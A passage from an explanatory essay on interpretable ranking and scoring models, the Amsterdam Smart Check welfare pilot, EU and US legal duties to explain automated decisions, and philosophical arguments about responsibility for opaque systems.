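Many models can be equally accurate, which makes explanations unstable but also supports Rudin's argument, because one of those models may be simple. But companies have little reason to look for it, since few customers would pay per prediction for a model that consists of three published rules.

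### Reading an additive model

Three rules are too crude to rank a long list. A generalised additive model, or GAM, makes finer distinctions and is still readable. It learns a separate function for each feature and adds up the results:

score = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃) + …

Here x₁ is the value of the first feature and f₁ is a curve that converts this value into points. The curve can bend, whereas a weighted sum allows only straight lines. An invented hotel search might have learned these three functions:

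| Distance to centre | Points | Price per night | Points | Guest rating | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 km | 4 | Under €60 | 0 | Under 7 | −3 |
| 1–5 km | 2 | €60–120 | 3 | 7–8.5 | 0 |
| Over 5 km | 0 | €120–200 | 1 | Over 8.5 | 3 |
| | | Over €200 | −2 | | |

Hotel A is 0.5 km from the centre, costs €150 and has a rating of 8, so it scores 4 + 1 + 0 = 5. Hotel B is 6 km away, costs €90 and has a rating of 9.1, so it scores 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. B ranks first because it gets 5 more points than A for price and rating, while A gets only 4 more for location. If A cut its price to €110, it would score 7 and overtake B. If A cut its price to €50, its score would fall to 4, and an engineer who finds that odd can check whether guests avoid very cheap rooms. This explanation easily meets the standard for following a ranking, and it is certain to match the computation because the system ranks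 the hotels by adding these same points.

Suppose that people searching on phones care more about distance. Giving every hotel 2 extra points for a phone search wouldn't change the order, so *Interpretable Learning-to-Rank with Generalized Additive Models* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lets the context change the weight of each curve instead. If a phone search multiplied the distance points by 1.5, hotel A would score 7 and beat hotel B. Each curve comes from a small neural network, but the network is easy to read because it has a single numerical input and anyone can plot its output.

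A plain additive model can't represent features that change each other's effects, so the best-fitting sum for the earlier viewing times predicted 8 seconds for an evening video instead of 10. The usual remedy is to add a few terms that each depend on two features at once, which a person can read as small tables.

The best-known model of this kind is the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM). *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes how an EBM trains on one feature at a time in repeated rounds, and can then train terms for pairs of features in a similar way. Each single-feature tree uses only that feature, so all the trees for a given feature add up to one curve, however many there are.

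### The cost in ranking quality

Web30K, a public dataset from Microsoft, contains over 30,000 search queries with about 120 graded documents each. Each document has 136 named features, such as PageRank and click counts. On this dataset, Zhuang and colleagues' readable additive model had an NDCG of 45.1 for the top ten results (where a perfect order scores 100), and an opaque neural network had 47.3. The training objective affected the score much more than readability did. The same kind of additive model scored only 36.5 when they trained it to predict each document's grade instead of the order.

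Lucchese, Nardini and colleagues (2022), in *ILMART*, made a readable version of LambdaMART. They restricted each tree to one feature, let the algorithm pick the most useful pairs, and then added trees for those pairs. They compared the result with other readable rankers on Web30K:

| Model | Pairs of features | NDCG, top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and colleagues' model, trained again | 0 | 45.7 |
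| ILMART without pairs | 0 | 47.1 |
| EBM | 50 | 48.0 |
| ILMART | 46 | 49.6 |
| LambdaMART without restrictions | no limit | about 52 |

The best readable model is about 2.5 points behind full LambdaMART, a difference Lucchese and colleagues call "still marked". In the earlier example of four graded pages, swapping the top two changed NDCG by 15.7 points on this scale, so the loss is about the same as making that mistake in one query out of six. A search company would probably consider that serious.

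ILMART is also less readable than the hotel table. The Web30K version has 79 curves and 46 pair terms, so a person who wants to know why one page ranked above another has 125 differences to compare, though many may be small.

No newer comparison of readable and opaque rankers by NDCG appears to have been published. Recent work mostly concerns the simpler task of predicting an outcome for each case.

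### Recent results on tables

These studies usually report AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (Krishnamoorthy, 2026) compared readable models with boosted trees on 24 real and 16 synthetic datasets. The compact model it proposes came within 1.4 points of the boosted trees on average, on a 100-point scale, with roughly 14 to 28 times fewer parts to inspect. This is close to what Rudin would predict, although the compact model did worse where three or more features had to be considered together. The EBM had a slightly higher AUC than the compact model, but its tables of values are much larger.

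Readable models can also do well at predicting quantities. In *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026), an EBM with four interactions ranked ahead of XGBoost on average. The researchers had found those interactions with the help of a large opaque model. Rudin accepts this use of black boxes as research tools, but not as the model that makes the decision.

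The most direct challenge to Rudin comes from Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. They turned explanations into predictors, on the reasoning that anyone who has a good description of a model should be able to work out roughly what it will predict. For SHAP, they plotted each feature's attributions against its values, averaged them into a curve, and added up the curves. These were the average AUCs for predicting the real outcomes:

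| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Black box, average of four types | 0.917 |
| Additive model trained on the data | 0.900 |
| Curves from SHAP explanations | 0.895 |
| Simple linear model | 0.883 |

Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, the black box orders about 17 more correctly than the additive model, and the SHAP curves order only 5 fewer correctly than the additive model. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that a black box with explanations "performs well", since its users keep the extra accuracy and lose little of what a readable model would have shown them.

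The comparison has several limits. The additive model had no terms for pairs of variables, so it was weaker than a typical EBM. AUC applies only to the 8 of the 13 real datasets that involve classification. Those 8 have 270 to 5,404 rows, cover subjects such as wine quality, spam and heart disease, and include no ranking tasks. The researchers also left out a well-known credit dataset because most of its columns have only two possible values, which makes it useless for comparing curves. Many lending and welfare records also consist mostly of such columns.

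A more basic problem with the conclusion is that the SHAP curves form an additive model, so they can't contain interactions. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the black box's remaining advantage over the readable model to interactions, so the explanation omits the source of that advantage. On average over all 13 datasets, the SHAP curves accounted for about 80% of the variation in the black boxes' outputs. An applicant whose rejection depended on the other 20% would get an explanation that left out the reason. Selbæk and Hammer say their results don't settle the debate, which also depends on whether people can audit and contest a decision.

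### Inputs without names

All these comparisons use tables of predefined features. Readable models are less useful when the input is raw text, an image or a history of clicks. *A Logical-Rule Autoencoder for Interpretable Recommendations* (2026) says that accurate recommenders with readable reasoning "remain scarce", because most learned ones work with internal numbers that have no names.

Computing a score by adding up terms doesn't make it readable if the terms have no recognizable meaning. *Generative Search and Recommendation at Shopify* (2026) describes a neural network with 350 million parameters that orders 250 candidate products for a shopper. Part of each product's score is the dot product of two lists of 128 numbers, one for the product and one for the query. For a given search, this part is therefore a sum of 128 terms, but no term stands for anything like price or colour.

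Companies also sometimes withhold feature names. Yahoo published a ranking dataset with up to 700 features without disclosing what they mean. ILMART reduces these to 153 curves, but outsiders who plot them still can't interpret them.

Whether someone has turned the material being ranked into named measurements matters more than what kind of material it is. Web pages are text, but Web30K and Google's hand-crafted signals both describe them by named features. *Cleo* (2026) describes a shopping chatbot that divides the work. A language model translates a vague request, such as a laptop for video editing, into requirements, such as a dedicated graphics processor. A fixed formula then removes laptops of the wrong brand or graphics type and ranks the rest by how far their price, memory, storage and screen size are from the request. The user can see and correct the requirements, even if nobody can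 trace how the language model arrived at them. A social feed would be harder to divide this way, because it mostly works from a history of behaviour instead of a stated request.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried a readable model for a high-stakes decision. Its Smart Check system chose which welfare applications investigators should examine more closely. According to a 2025 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, the system was an explainable boosting machine (EBM) with 15 features, and it flagged any application that scored above 0.56. The Dutch government's algorithm register also lists 15 inputs. None of them was gender or ethnic background, though the designers knew that other features could stand in for them.

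The city took many other precautions. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions outside academics, consultants, a correction for bias, and a council of welfare recipients, which sharply criticized the project. When journalists asked for documents and code, the city provided them immediately.

Amsterdam first tested the model on applications from 2021 and 2022, with no consequences for the applicants. People without Dutch citizenship were 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged than Dutch citizens. But whether this model was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure:

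| Original model | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model treated Dutch people worse. The city chose the middle measure because it wanted to spread the burden of unjustified investigations evenly. It then retrained the model, weighting past cases by the applicant's nationality and the outcome. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same share of wrongful flags, although the gap between full-time parents and other people grew.

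From June to August 2023, the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. This time, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number mostly rose, and investigators were hardly any more likely to find a problem than before. The city announced in November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot.

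Readability did make some things easier. Designers of an EBM can see how much each feature contributes to any score, whereas the journalists who studied Rotterdam's 500 trees had to experiment on the model to find out. The EBM had only 15 features, so its designers could also consider whether each one might be a proxy for nationality or gender.

But a curve doesn't show which people have which features. Suppose a recent previous application adds enough points to get someone flagged. Among applicants who have done nothing wrong, 30% of women and 20% of men have one, so the model wrongly flags women 50% more often. If the percentages swap the next year, the bias reverses but the curve stays the same. Nobody has shown that this happened in Amsterdam, and Lighthouse Reports doesn't identify the cause of the reversal there. The journalists measured the biases by counting wrongful flags in each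 group, which works equally well with a black box.

Readable curves also could not correct the training data. The model learned from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labels were open to subjective interpretation. An EBM trained on caseworkers' prejudices reproduces them, and people can't tell from its plotted curves which patterns are prejudices and which are real warning signs. More than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of recipients. Lighthouse Reports suspects that this mismatch left the threshold too low, which would explain the extra investigations and would have been easy to fix.

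The figures come from analyses the city ran on its own data for the journalists, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results. Amsterdam also didn't run an opaque model on the same applications, so the pilot can't show whether one would have done better. An opaque model would have learned from the same labels and been used on the same new applicants.

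## What explanation does the law require?

The laws below give particular people a right to particular information about certain decisions. None of them requires anyone to use a readable model, but a company with an opaque one must still find a way to supply that information. A rejected loan applicant can often demand much more than someone who dislikes the order of a feed.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

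Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If a company relies on the contract or consent exception, the person can still give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

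Articles 13 to 15 add a duty to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved". The regulation's introductory text gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a significant decision, but the order of two posts in a feed would rarely qualify.

Lawyers long disagreed about whether this gives people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. The regulation mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" only in recital 71, part of the introductory text, which isn't binding by itself. Two rulings on credit scores by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) have largely settled the matter.

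The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused OQ a loan because of her SCHUFA score. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score and to erase some of her data. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets.

SCHUFA also argued, more basically, that it only calculated a number and the bank made the decision. If the Court had accepted this, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank didn't know how SCHUFA had arrived at the number. The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, in the wording reproduced by the law firm Michalsons. The case then went back to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption for credit scoring was valid.

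The "draws strongly" test could also apply to other ranked lists. A welfare recipient near the top of Rotterdam's fraud list could argue that officials drew strongly on the model's score. But the ruling is about contracts, and a court might not consider an investigation significant enough.

### A ten-euro phone contract

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* points out that the SCHUFA ruling established who must provide the information but not what it must contain. The CJEU answered the second question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

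A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman known as CK a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit standing too low. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic involved. Dun & Bradstreet appealed and lost in 2019, but still disclosed nothing more. Yet the information it had already given CK suggested that her credit was very good, according to the court in Vienna that later heard the case.

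Dun & Bradstreet had also told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". This reveals little, because the phrase can accurately describe scores in which the same data have very different effects. Suppose a company adds an applicant's age in years to the number of years at their current address, giving each a weight of 1. Ages might range from 18 to 80 and most people's time at an address from 0 to 10 years, so age decides nearly every comparison between applicants. If the company first converts both numbers to a scale from 0 to 1 and keeps the same weights, they matter about equally.

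The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought that CK should receive at least:

- the personal data that went into the score;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value that the company assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check the company's account.

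The CJEU, by contrast, held that CK has "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must cover the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, because neither would help her understand the decision well enough to contest it. The Court added that complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining.

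This is very close to the distinction between tracing the steps of a computation and having a reason for its result. The Court then suggested a way to comply that doesn't require anyone to understand the model. The Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how much a change in her data would have changed the result. Such an explanation is called a counterfactual, for example "with three years at your current address instead of one, you would have got the contract". A company can produce one for even the most opaque neural network, provided it has kept the version that made the decision.

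The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is merely plausible, but CK would find it hard to tell whether she had been given one. She could have used the expert's list to recalculate her score and catch a false account, but a single counterfactual gives her no way to test the company's claim. The ruling doesn't forbid giving her the formula as well as a readable explanation, which would solve this problem for a simple score but would not help much with a model of 500 trees.

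### Trade secrets and other people's data

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected it from disclosing more. Austrian law supported this argument, since it generally denied access to personal data when access would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that such a general rule cannot apply. A company that claims a secret must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the applicant may see.

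The same procedure applies if an explanation would reveal other people's data. This is likely to matter for rankings, since an item's position depends on its competitors. A job applicant ranked eleventh for ten interview places can't fully understand why without knowing something about the applicant ranked tenth. Under this ruling, the company can't refuse outright to explain, but it may have to show the comparison to a judge instead of the applicant.

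A judge who receives a secret scoring table can read it. But even the engineers who built a large neural network cannot understand it by reading its parameters, so a judge who receives them will need an expert to run experiments.

### Proposals to change the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that under the proposal Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. Many national governments complained that the Commission had not assessed the package's likely effects.

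The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April paper for negotiations among the governments, keeps the prohibition and clarifies that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. That would make the exception easier for lenders to use, but the applicant could still ask for an explanation. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft by two European Parliament committees also largely preserves the safeguards.

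None of this is law yet. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council agreed its position on 21 October 2026 and that Parliament expects to agree its own in February. A less prominent change in the Council's text would let a company treat a request for personal data as excessive if it can show "an abusive intention", for instance when someone sends many similar requests only to harm the company (Lewis Silkin, *Digital Rulebook*, 2026). People use such requests to get information about automated decisions, so the change could make explanations harder to obtain if companies are quick to suspect abuse.

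### The "main parameters" of a ranking

Two other EU laws deal with rankings directly, and neither requires the ranking to have a serious effect on anyone.

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms that use recommender systems, except small companies, to describe the "main parameters" of these systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. The description must include the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have for changing the parameters.

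Article 5 of the platform-to-business regulation protects businesses that depend on a ranking, such as hotels on a booking site. It also requires search engines to publish a description of how they rank results for website owners. The description must let businesses understand whether and how the ranking takes account of the characteristics of what they offer. Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms, or anything that would make it easy to manipulate results in ways that harm consumers.

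Both duties require only a general description of the system, so every user or business gets the same text. A user cannot invoke them to find out why a stranger's article was ranked above a friend's photograph.

Even a general description is difficult to write, because "main" can mean several things. Take three of the weights that X published in August 2026, with invented average probabilities:

| Predicted action | Weight | Average probability | Average effect on score |
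|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting the post | −234 | 0.00003 | −0.007 |
| Copying the link | 20 | 0.0005 | 0.010 |
| Liking | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.025 |

Reporting is the most important of the three by weight and the least important by average effect. Neither order necessarily explains why one particular post ranks above another, since the two posts may be equally likely to get a like. Article 27 doesn't specify which kind of importance a platform should describe.

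Meta's line about what people like, comment on and watch, "among thousands of other signals", is typical of the explanations Facebook's users get. It comes from an announcement, not from Facebook's terms, and Meta publishes longer lists of signals elsewhere. From this line alone, users can learn that their behaviour matters, which most had probably guessed, but not whether a comment counts for more than a like, or why, so they couldn't predict the effect of either. If the terms contained nothing more, they would fall well short of what Article 27 requires.

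X's published weights are much more informative. But a platform can truthfully name "how likely you are to reply" as a main parameter even when nobody can explain how its system estimates that likelihood.

Both articles remain in force. The title of the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a progress report on the Digital Omnibus, lists the platform-to-business regulation but not the DSA. The Commission wants to repeal the platform-to-business regulation and keep only a few provisions until the end of 2032, and Article 5 isn't one of them. The Council's April paper would keep Article 5 indefinitely. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* describes the October position as a repeal of "parts of" the regulation, which is consistent with that. Under the Commission's version,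 hotels and website owners would lose a duty written for their benefit. Website owners might lose the most, because the DSA's Article 27 applies to platforms and not to search engines.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation. A person has this right when an organisation bases a decision on output from a high-risk AI system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk uses include credit scoring, selecting job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The person can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

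This right is wider than the GDPR's in one respect, since it also covers decisions that a human makes with the help of a model. A bank whose staff review every score could argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to it, but it couldn't use that argument to avoid Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide such a right, and the system's role in a decision is easier to describe than its logic. An organisation could describe that role by saying "The score determined which applications our staff read first", though it would still have to explain the main elements of its decision.

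The start date is not entirely clear. A separate omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*. It postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* records that the deal also set new dates for Article 26(11), which requires organisations to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make decisions about them.

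Article 86 is in a different chapter, whose original start date was 2 August 2026, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies. But it depends on the postponed rules that define a high-risk system, so it will probably be of little use to most people before December 2027.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The United States has no general right to an explanation, but since the 1970s lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, these must be the principal reasons, and they must be specific. A lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the required score. Under the official commentary, the reasons must relate to factors the system actually scored, and a lender must disclose a factor such as the age of a car even if the applicant can't see its relevance. The lender doesn't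 have to say how or why the factor counted against the applicant.

The commentary accepts two ways of finding the principal reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Here is an invented scorecard with a pass mark of 105:

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
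|---|---|---|---|
| Length of credit history | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Use of available credit | 15 | 35 | 38 |
| Missed payments | 25 | 40 | 42 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 10 points behind on credit history, 20 on use of credit and 15 on missed payments, so a letter with two reasons would name use of credit and missed payments. Compared with all applicants, the gaps are 25, 23 and 17, so the letter would name credit history and use of credit. The reasons depend on the baseline, as they do with Shapley values. Both letters are legal and true, but they give the applicant different ideas about what to improve.

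The lender can read these points from the scorecard. A neural network or a set of boosted trees has no such points, so a lender that uses one needs a post hoc method. The reasons that method produces may not be the actual reasons for the decision.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give accurate reasons for its decisions. The Bureau warned that post hoc explanations are approximations and said that lenders must be able to check their accuracy. In a 2023 circular, it said that lenders can't just pick the nearest reason from its sample form if that reason doesn't reflect what the model used.

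The circulars are a weak basis for predicting what the bureau will do now. They never bound lenders as a regulation does, and in May 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, withdrew 67 guidance documents at once. It is now less likely to press the circulars' position. But the act and Regulation B still require specific and accurate reasons, with no exception for complicated models, so a court could reach the same conclusion without the circulars.

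### Two court cases

When a US government body uses a score against someone, that person can also invoke the constitutional right to due process, which broadly means a fair procedure. Two well-known cases depended on whether people could check a secret score, and the courts reached different results.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin. The judge had referred to his high risk scores from COMPAS, the proprietary system for predicting re-arrest. Loomis argued that he could not test the scores' accuracy because the company that sold COMPAS kept the system's weights secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument, reasoning that Loomis had seen the scores and could check the information used to produce them, which came from public records and his own answers.

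The court barred judges from using a score to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required that they receive written warnings with it. One warning is that the company won't disclose how it calculates the scores. It is doubtful that this helps much, since a judge who knows the weights are secret still can't tell whether a particular score is too high.

Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to rate teachers by how much their pupils' test results improved compared with the software's predictions. Teachers could lose their jobs over a low rating. SAS kept the calculations secret and the district didn't check them, so nobody outside SAS could find out if a data error or a fault in the code had made a rating wrong. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge held that the teachers' due process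 claim could go to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify their ratings.

The ratings also depended on one another. Correcting one teacher's data meant rerunning the whole analysis, which could change other teachers' scores, and the district considered this too expensive. A teacher could therefore find a mistake and be unable to get the score corrected.

The court in Loomis thought it was enough that he could check the inputs, but the Houston judge thought the teachers also needed to be able to check the calculation. The facts differed too, since COMPAS was one consideration among several, whereas a rating could be the main reason for ending a teacher's contract. Houston wasn't a final victory for the teachers' argument, because the judge rejected their other main claims and the case ended in a settlement. The district agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of ratings they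 couldn't verify.

The Houston judge reasoned that if a public body can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to stop the body from using it and let the company keep it secret. He did not order SAS to publish anything.

### Secrecy or opacity

The two American cases were about secrecy. If SAS had handed over its code and data, the teachers' experts could have recalculated every rating, which would have mostly resolved the complaint about verification. With the same disclosure for a network like Phoenix, experts could recalculate a result perfectly, but no one could explain the reason for it. A court that followed the Houston reasoning might well find that disclosure sufficient.

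The other duties ask for something intelligible, so they reach beyond secrecy. But an organisation could meet most of them with a model that its own engineers can't follow:

| Duty | Who can rely on it | What could satisfy it with an opaque model |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person whom an automated decision affects | A true counterfactual |
| DSA, Article 27 | Every user, through the same text | The predicted actions, their weights and the reasons for the weights |
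| Platform-to-business regulation, Article 5 | Sellers and website owners | A general account of what the ranking takes into consideration |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The person whom a high-risk system's output affects | The score's place in the procedure, and the main factors in the decision |
| US credit rules | Rejected applicants | The principal factors, if the lender can show that they are the real ones |

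The US credit rules come closest to requiring that somebody understand the model, because a lender must give, and be able to defend, a short list of the actual reasons for each refusal. By the reasoning of the 2022 circular, a lender that can't validate its explanations would have to change its model. Article 15 could become equally demanding if courts require companies to prove that their explanations describe what was "actually applied". So far the CJEU has only dealt with a company that explained almost nothing.

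All these duties concern the model that the organisation used. A lender may truthfully tell an applicant that two more years at her address would have got her the loan, but she has no right to learn that the lender trained ten equally accurate models and that six of them would have accepted her.

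## Can anyone be held to account for a ranking that nobody can explain?

The laws on explanation entitle people to information about a ranking, but they don't settle who is to blame if it causes harm. That question is hardest when the people who built the system cannot say why it produced the result. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that sometimes nobody is to blame for what a learning machine does.

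### The responsibility gap

Matthias's argument has four steps:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict how it will behave.
2. A learning machine changes with experience, so neither its makers nor its operators can predict its behaviour.
3. Neither group therefore has enough control over it.
4. So neither group is responsible for what it does.

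One of Matthias's examples is a lift that learns from experience which floors to serve. It could leave someone stranded even though no programmer wrote a rule telling it to. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame people for something they couldn't control, and that society must therefore either give up such machines or accept harms for which no one is responsible.

Feeds seem to fit the argument well. Suppose a video app shows a teenager with an eating disorder 300 dieting videos in a week. A network selected those videos, not an engineer, and no one can interpret the network's parameters.

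But the argument uses "predict" in two senses. Step 2 is true of particular results, since nobody could have said in advance which 300 videos would appear. Step 1 is plausible only if it means predicting kinds of results. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite or when, but people still blame an owner who knew the dog was aggressive and let it off the lead. Likewise, an engineer who trains a feed to maximise viewing time can foresee that it will show some people more and more of something that is bad for them.

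Even when the makers of a ranking system can't interpret the trained model, they choose its objective, the data it learns from, and whether to release it. Someone at X decided that a predicted reply should count ten times as much as a predicted like, and that person can be asked to explain the decision.

Some rankings cause a kind of harm that their makers did not foresee. When Twitter introduced its personalised feed in 2016, its staff may have had no reason to expect that it would amplify right-wing parties more than left-wing ones. After the company's own study found this effect in 2021, it could no longer claim ignorance, and keeping the ranking as it was became a choice. So nobody can be held to account for what an unforeseeable harm does to its first victims, but the makers can be held to account once they know about the harm, or once a reasonable amount of testing would have revealed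 it.

A more stubborn problem, which has little to do with machine learning, is that many people share responsibility for a ranking. In a large company, one team sets the weights, another collects the data, and a manager approves the launch, so each can blame the others. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed this "problem of many hands" in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), when most software consisted of rules that programmers had written themselves. A company can reduce the problem by making a named person responsible for each system, even if that person cannot interpret the model.

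### Liability and blame

The law can also hold a manufacturer strictly liable, which means that it must pay for the harm a defective product causes even if it took every reasonable care. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products sold from 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. A court must presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A system's opacity, which Matthias treats as an excuse, can therefore count against the manufacturer.

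The directive covers injuries (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property or data. It does not cover a shop's loss of customers because a search engine ranked it too low. Compensation also leaves some demands unmet. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, distinguishes several kinds of responsibility, including culpability and the duty of officials to justify their decisions to the public. A welfare recipient who is compensated for a wrongful investigation may still want an official to defend the decision to use the model.

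In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the political scientist Mark Bovens defines accountability as having to explain and justify one's conduct to a forum, such as a court or a parliament, that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. An executive can explain the company's conduct, including why it ranks videos by viewing time, what tests it ran before the launch and what it did about the results, without being able to say why a particular video came third.

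### Is an explanation owed at all?

Some philosophers think this isn't enough for the people a decision affects. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), Kate Vredenburgh bases such a right on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, the ability to represent their own interests to the institutions that make decisions about them. This ability matters before a decision, because people who know the rules can plan around them, and afterward, because people can't contest a mistake they can't identify.

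Vredenburgh argues that people are owed two kinds of explanation. A causal explanation describes which rule and which facts led to the decision, and a normative one describes what justifies the rule. A rejected applicant for a benefit might learn that the office counts savings above €5,000 against applicants, that it recorded hers as €7,000, and that the limit exists to direct money to people without reserves. She can then object that the figure is wrong or that the limit is unfair. Vredenburgh accepts that providing explanations has drawbacks but considers them tolerable.

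Her argument is strongest for institutions that have power over people who can't easily avoid them. It supports a right to an explanation from a welfare office much better than from a social feed, which a user can close. The case of a musician or small shop that depends on a feed for income is somewhere in between.

Alex John London, a bioethicist at Carnegie Mellon University, takes nearly the opposite view of medicine. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium for decades without knowing how it stabilised mood. Meanwhile, plausible theories about mechanisms have led doctors to use treatments that didn't work. London argues that when knowledge of causes is this patchy, a system's carefully tested accuracy can matter more than whether anyone can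 explain it. His condition is that people use a system only for the task for which its accuracy has been established.

London's argument depends on two conditions that medicine often meets and ranking often doesn't. The doctor and the patient want the same result, and they can eventually find out whether the system was right, for example from a biopsy. A lender and an applicant have partly conflicting interests. The lender also never learns whether the people it rejected would have repaid, so it can't count all of its mistakes. For a feed, people don't even agree on what counts as a mistake. London's argument may therefore justify using a black box to read X-rays but not an equally opaque one to reject loans.

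### Are people any less opaque?

A further objection to demanding explanations is that people can't explain their own decisions very well either. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, describes an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical. People chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. When the researchers suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had played any part.

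Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, share Esposito's complaint that critics hold machines to a stricter standard than people. They propose asking for the same kind of explanation from both, one that gives the aims and considerations behind a decision rather than the internal mechanics. Demanding more from machines could mean rejecting an accurate system in favour of a person who is less accurate and just as hard to understand.

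This is a good objection to anyone who thinks that putting a human in charge makes a decision transparent. But one reason to apply different standards is scale. Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman argue in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022) that an arbitrary decision is much worse when the same system makes it everywhere. Suppose ten lenders each reject 30% of a group of equally good applicants for no good reason. The chance that all ten reject a particular applicant is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million, if they decide independently, but 30% if they all use the same model.

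Institutions check people's judgements even though nobody can fully see how people reach them. Courts allow appeals, universities use second markers, and discrimination law lets a claimant point to a pattern of results without having to prove what the employer was thinking. Most of these checks examine the procedure or the results, which requires little insight into how the decision-maker thinks. The comparison with people is therefore a stronger argument for similar checks on machines than for giving up on checks.

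### Proving that the rules were followed

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), a group of computer scientists and lawyers, set out a way to check a procedure without revealing it in *Accountable Algorithms*. Their goal is procedural regularity. This means that an organisation fixed its rule in advance, applied the same rule to everyone, and didn't design it to hurt a particular person. For a lender, the method would work roughly like this:

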